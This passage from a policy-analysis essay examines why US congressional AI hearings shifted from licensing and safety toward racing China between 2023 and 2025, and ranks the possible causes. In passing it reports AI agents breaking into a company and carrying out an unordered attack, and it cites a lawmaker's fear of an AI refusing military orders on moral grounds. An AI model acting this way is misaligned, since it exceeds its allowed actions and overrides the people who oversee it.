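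As late as September 2024, Blumenthal was promising a licensing bill. Three important changes came later: Cruz held hearings about winning the AI race, an administration hostile to safety rules took office, and the big developers publicly backed away from licensing.

### Party control

If party control explains the change, Senate hearings should have changed in January 2025 and House hearings much less. It should also be true that Democrats avoided describing AI as a race with China, and that testimony about losing control of AI stayed rare for as long as Republicans chaired the committees.

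The Senate Commerce Committee's hearings fit well with the explanation that party control drove the change. Under Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, the hearing titles were about transparency and privacy. Under Ted Cruz, a Republican, the committee heard four executives on how to win the AI race. Republicans also accounted for nearly all the growth in senators' questions about China. The House fits this explanation less well because its witness lists changed a good deal under the same Republican majority, although the arrival of a Republican president may be part of the reason they changed.

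Democrats also framed AI as a race with China. Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Adam Thierer, whom House Republicans invited to talk about DeepSeek in April 2025, had testified ten months earlier at Heinrich's Joint Economic Committee hearing on AI and economic growth. The committee's Republicans may have picked him, since the minority usually gets a witness, but a Democrat chaired the hearing.

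The return of risk testimony is even harder to explain this way. In June 2025 a Republican chair heard testimony from Beall (2025), whose written statement said that the people building advanced AI were buying remote bunkers. In 2026, with Republicans still in charge, Hawley held his hearing on rogue agents. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April roundtable on AI's potential that turned to existential concerns. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop the American military from using lethal force because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. This is a worry about losing control of AI, though few of the 2023 witnesses would have described that risk as he did.

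Individual politicians explain the change better than parties do. Cruz and Hawley, both Republicans, ran very different hearings. Hawley had been worried about AI companies since 2023, when he was in the minority. The president matters too, since most Republicans at Hawley's hearing took positions close to Trump's.

### Chinese progress

Chinese models got much closer to American ones. Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, which used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025. In R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), Thierer described an "AI vibe shift" and said the race with China had become the dominant concern in Congress.

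DeepSeek did not start the shift. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out, too soon for the model to have influenced him. China's ambitions were not new either. Thierer noted in April 2025 testimony for the R Street Institute that the Chinese Communist Party had declared years earlier that it wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

About a quarter of Democrats named China at each of the two Altman hearings, which suggests that DeepSeek did not alarm everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also points out that the US repeatedly loosened its export controls, though a government mainly afraid of Chinese AI would presumably keep its best chips away from China. The administration's defenders could reply that Chinese developers who buy American chips stay dependent on them. Nvidia made roughly this argument, while Anthropic and the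 China committee thought the opposite.

Fear of China also does not lead to any single policy. Hawley wanted to decouple from China and to license American companies. Clark used Chinese competition to argue for export controls and government testing. DeepSeek became a vivid new example for people who already wanted less regulation or more power stations, and for supporters of export controls. Without DeepSeek, the House Science Committee would have held a different hearing that April, but Cruz would probably have held much the same hearing in May.

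### What the companies needed

A developer planning a $500 billion building programme needs land, power and chips, and may see a licensing agency as another source of delay. If this explains the change, the companies' requests should have changed as their needs did, regardless of who was questioning them.

There is good evidence that AI developers encouraged the change. In March 2025 the leading developers sent the White House suggestions for its AI Action Plan, and Abiri quotes several of these submissions. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked officials to remove barriers to deploying AI rapidly and warned that an energy shortage could push developers abroad, though it also wanted the government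 to be able to assess powerful systems quickly. OpenAI sent its submission eight weeks before Altman testified, so his position was not just a reaction to Cruz's loaded question.

Lobbying on data centres grew faster than lobbying on AI as a whole. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found 68 people lobbying on data centres in 2022 and more than 400 in 2025.

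Sceptics would add that the companies were pursuing their interests in 2023 too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies regulatory capture theory to AI, quoting the economist George Stigler's claim that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry". On this view, OpenAI liked licensing because it could afford the costs and a start-up could not. The theory can also explain why a company stopped asking for licences, but only if its circumstances had changed. By then, the companies were spending far more on construction and faced free Chinese models that an American licence could not keep out. These changes make a shift in OpenAI's interests plausible, but no document made public so far shows OpenAI reasoning this way.

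The companies' interests also differed. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and Anthropic wanted to stop those sales. In December 2025 Anthropic sent its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, to testify before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee. The hearing and his statement shared the title *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025).

Some in the industry promoted the idea of a race with China rather than just adapting to it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". But the 275 measures of early 2023 suggest that Washington was already receptive to the idea. Company interests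 explain what Altman and Smith said much better than why Cruz agreed with them before they had spoken.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The table combines Tanglis and O'Grady's count of lobbyists with spending figures from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* and the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Amounts marked "about" come from subtracting one reported figure from another or working back from a growth rate.

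| Year | People who lobbied on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | about $0.3m | $0.21m | about $0.6m |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | about $1.8m | about $0.7m | $0.64m |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | $2.99m | $3.1m | $4.95m |

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge "effectively throttled" federal regulation. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* had already reported in September 2024 that lawmakers and lobbyists saw the lack of progress on AI bills as a sign that the industry's lobbying campaign was succeeding.

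The number of AI lobbyists grew by 66 per cent in 2023, 40 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2025, so it grew fastest in the year when senators were most interested in licences. This timing makes it harder to explain the change in the hearings by lobbying. Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024) reports that clients sent more than 1,100 lobbyists to lobby the White House on AI in 2023, the year Biden signed his executive order on it. Companies may have hired lobbyists because regulation looked likely, and the lobbyists may then have helped to prevent it. The figures cannot show how much difference the lobbyists made.

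OpenAI did not hire its first federal lobbyists until November 2023, six months after Altman won over the Judiciary subcommittee. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute thought the friendly hearing reflected the success of smaller events, such as Altman's private dinner with lawmakers. The industry already had influence in Congress when it was warning about risk, and it kept that influence after its message changed.

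Nvidia spent most of its 2025 lobbying money after the best-known hearings. Issue One put the company's spending at $1.6 million for the first half of the year, which leaves more than $3 million for the second half. Anthropic lobbied partly for stricter rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on subjects that included export controls and safety standards.

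The count of AI lobbyists includes anyone who mentioned AI even once in a year, and software companies employed less than a third of them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, and nearly $300 million since the start of 2023. Firms do not have to separate AI from other subjects in their filings, which inflates the estimate, but it also leaves out companies' own lobbying staff, which lowers it.

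Campaign money came too late to explain the hearings of spring 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) reported its launch in late August. The network told NOTUS that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million by the end of the year, but the main super PAC's filing showed $50.3 million. Nonprofit affiliates do not have to name their donors, so outsiders cannot check the rest.

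A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two sides spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write a state AI safety law. He lost, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

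In November, the candidate Leading the Future had spent the most to support in a competitive race also lost. It had spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The spending may still have frightened some members into silence, which election results would not show. But it came too late to save the moratorium, which the Senate had rejected before Leading the Future existed, and it did not stop Hawley's hearing.

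### Failed bills and the backlash

In May 2023 AI licensing had no official sponsor, and Graham, a Republican, could support it as easily as Blumenthal, a Democrat. Over the next sixteen months, Biden signed his executive order on AI, the European Union adopted its AI Act, and California's legislature passed SB 1047. These measures gave opponents specific requirements to criticise and gave Republicans a Democratic president's policy to oppose.

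The backlash was already under way at the March 2024 hearing on White House overreach, eight months before the election and ten months before R1. Thierer (2024) told the committee that Europe had regulated its way "to last place", quoting a newspaper headline, and that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American. He added that it was better to have such companies in the United States than in China. Cruz made a very similar argument in May 2025.

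According to the R Street Institute, the May 2025 House hearing on state AI laws was also meant to examine the EU's AI Act and whether Europe was discriminating against American firms. Thierer (2025), in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, said that a "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect" were putting pressure on American developers. The Brussels Effect is the tendency of companies to follow European rules everywhere because one set is simpler than several. Smith had described the same tendency to senators when discussing privacy. Thierer feared that California would have a similar influence inside the United States.

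The comparison with Europe is weak evidence about AI regulation. The American tech giants were already large long before the AI Act, and neither the Act's duties for general-purpose models nor SB 1047 was in force in May 2025. The critics were mostly objecting to costs they expected. The timing of the backlash does, however, support it as an explanation for the change in the hearings.

The failure of federal bills also led states to write their own laws, and by 2025 the industry's most urgent request was for relief from those laws. Many members of Congress who would have been arguing about a federal licence were instead arguing about whether federal law should override state laws.

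The backlash against AI regulation also reached Europe, which the change of Senate chairs can't explain. The AI Now Institute, which opposed the backlash, described a total reversal in the US federal government's attitude to regulation and a growing reluctance in Europe to regulate. But in Congress the backlash was strongest among Republicans and used arguments that companies liked, so its influence there is hard to separate from that of party politics and company interests.

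### Fading alarm

Perhaps members stopped worrying because nothing terrible had happened. Carvao (2025), writing two days after the Senate Commerce hearing, criticized the political rhetoric but thought the discussion showed growing maturity about how to promote innovation while keeping safeguards. On that reading, members had moved from alarm in 2023 to a more sensible approach.

Fading concern about catastrophic risk explains only the two Altman hearings well. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, published in July 2024, found that American policymakers had recently begun to discuss AGI and its risks. It quotes Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, on the fear that AI could end humanity: "I don't think we can afford to ignore that". Toner and Saunders testified two months later. The public was still concerned too. Bloomberg Government cites a 2025 Pew survey in which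 half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

When Altman testified in May 2025, it was also too early to declare the warnings wrong. In July 2023 Amodei had expected the danger of large biological attacks in two to three years, so the earliest date in his forecast was still two months away. Bengio's forecast extended decades ahead.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives another reason not to judge AI's risks by a lack of visible harm. It argues that companies facing regulation have an interest in asking for more evidence and in influencing what researchers find, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. By the time the evidence is undeniable, a rule may come too late. This is a fair warning about delay, but it doesn't show that any particular forecast is right.

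Congress had heard about loss of control for three years, but the issue became urgent in 2026 because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. The subject may have received little attention in May 2025 because there was no recent incident to ask about. If so, lawmakers were still concerned but had no occasion to raise the issue.

### Abiri on regulation as surrender

Several of these explanations rest on the assumption that a race with China is naturally a reason for fewer rules. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, tries to explain why so many people accept this assumption and why he thinks it is mistaken.

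He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that every month of extra speed helps national security more than preventing any danger through oversight would, so a country should win first and write the rules afterwards. Once people accept it, they treat questions with many reasonable answers, such as how long a test should take and who should run it, as matters of national survival. Anyone who proposes a rule seems to be helping the other side. Companies like the idea because it frees them from oversight, and politicians like it because it is simple.

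Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are true. The first is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. He points out that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and nearly twelve times its private investment, yet the performance gap almost closed in thirteen months. Methods spread through published research, free models and researchers who change jobs. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold in under two years.

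The second assumption is that rules slow developers enough to matter. Abiri thinks good rules often help, because companies invest more confidently when they know what the law requires. Most of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and it may not apply to a licence that could delay a product for months.

The third is that winning the AI race makes a country safer overall. Abiri argues that in the near term, deregulation removes protections against cyberattacks and disinformation. In the medium term, it makes biological weapons easier to get. In the long term, it encourages each country to deploy AGI that nobody can control. If both countries reason this way, each drops its safeguards because of the other, and both end up less secure.

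The third part of the argument is the most convincing, because an uncontrollable system endangers the country that builds it, even if that country is first. The first part also supports the opposite conclusion. If the American lead is only a few months, a delay of a few months could lose it. Abiri would answer that such a short lead is not worth much. Schmidt, who told House members that the first country to reach superintelligence would change the balance of power, would say that those few months might be decisive. Neither can prove the point, because nobody has yet had such a lead to use.

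Abiri also makes the framing of AI as a race look more uniform than it was. He attributes a remark about letting academics and entrepreneurs release models "without huge barriers" to Brad Smith, but the transcript shows that Nvidia's William Dally said it, and Smith supported licences throughout that hearing. Abiri reads Amodei's 2023 testimony as encouraging acceleration, though Amodei had asked for compulsory tests. The race framing makes it easier to oppose regulation, but Hawley and Clark used it for other purposes.

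In July 2023 the Chinese government dropped a plan to require licences in advance for all generative AI services, apparently to help its companies compete. But it kept security assessments and compulsory filings about algorithms, which is some evidence against the claim that American rules would have no equivalent abroad.

### The case that competition is a real constraint

The people who turned the hearings toward China in 2025 had reasons that do not depend on company profits. Congress cannot regulate DeepSeek, so a rule that delays an American model may still leave the public exposed to the same risk from a company that American officials cannot inspect. Ernst's claim in 2026 that China would not join a pause is a guess, but it is reasonable to plan for that outcome until there is an agreement that both sides can verify.

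This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against incident reporting, better security at AI companies or a short test.

Others thought the 2023 hearings had exaggerated the danger. A Carnegie Endowment (2023) article argued that it was far from certain that improving existing methods would ever reproduce the breadth of human intelligence, and that impressive results on some tasks could mislead people into expecting more. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described deep divisions behind the testimony and public statements: some people feared far-off dangers that sounded like science fiction, some were alarmed by existing chatbots and deepfakes, and others wanted revenue. A panel of three witnesses who all warned about AI's risks, like the one in July 2023, could make experts seem more united than they were.

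There was some exaggeration, part of it by senators. In July, for example, Amodei corrected Blumenthal's timeline for superhuman AI. But later events have supported the witnesses' fears more than the Carnegie article's doubts about capability. By September 2026, AI was writing almost all the code at OpenAI and Anthropic, and hundreds of agents had carried out an attack that nobody had ordered.

A person can also take the danger seriously and still oppose a licensing agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI companies could gain great influence over a central regulator without corruption, and that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage. Hawley raised a similar objection in 2023.

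### Ranking the explanations

The ranking below is a judgement about how much each cause contributed to the difference between the hearings of 2023 and those of 2025.

| Rank | Explanation | What it explains best | Main evidence against it | Confidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New chairs and a new president | Senate titles and panels in 2025 | Innovation came first by May 2024; risk hearings returned under the same majority | High |
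| 2 | Company interests | Developers' retreat from licensing | Many members already agreed with them | Fairly high |
| 3 | Failed bills and backlash | The change during 2024; the fight over state laws | Hard to separate from party and company interests | Moderate |
| 4 | Chinese progress | Republicans' growing attention to China | Race framing came years before R1 | Moderate as a boost, low as the origin |
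| 5 | Lobbying and campaign money | The lack of new federal laws | Lobbying grew fastest in 2023; the super PACs came after the hearings | Low for the hearings, moderate for the laws |
| 6 | Fading alarm | The lack of questions about catastrophe in May 2025 | Other hearings took up AGI in 2024 and 2025 | Low |

The top two causes could be swapped. Company interests are the better explanation for why Altman and Smith stopped asking for licences, and Cruz is the better explanation for why Congress wanted to hear from them about winning. The backlash might also deserve a higher place, since it was the only one of the top three causes that was clearly at work in Congress before the 2024 election.

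The causes also interacted. Companies lobbied chairs who already agreed with them, and Trump took advice from technology investors. A few dozen hearings cannot show what would have happened without any one of these causes, so their order of importance is less certain than two findings based only on dates. DeepSeek did not start the shift towards competition, and super PAC money did not cause the spring 2025 hearings.

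January 2027 will be a better test of the first two explanations, because Democrats will take over the committees while the companies still need power and chips and China is still close behind. If hearing titles and panels change quickly but developers keep opposing a government veto, the ranking of these explanations will look about right. If the new chairs also hold hearings on how to win the competition with China, party control will have mattered less than it now seems.
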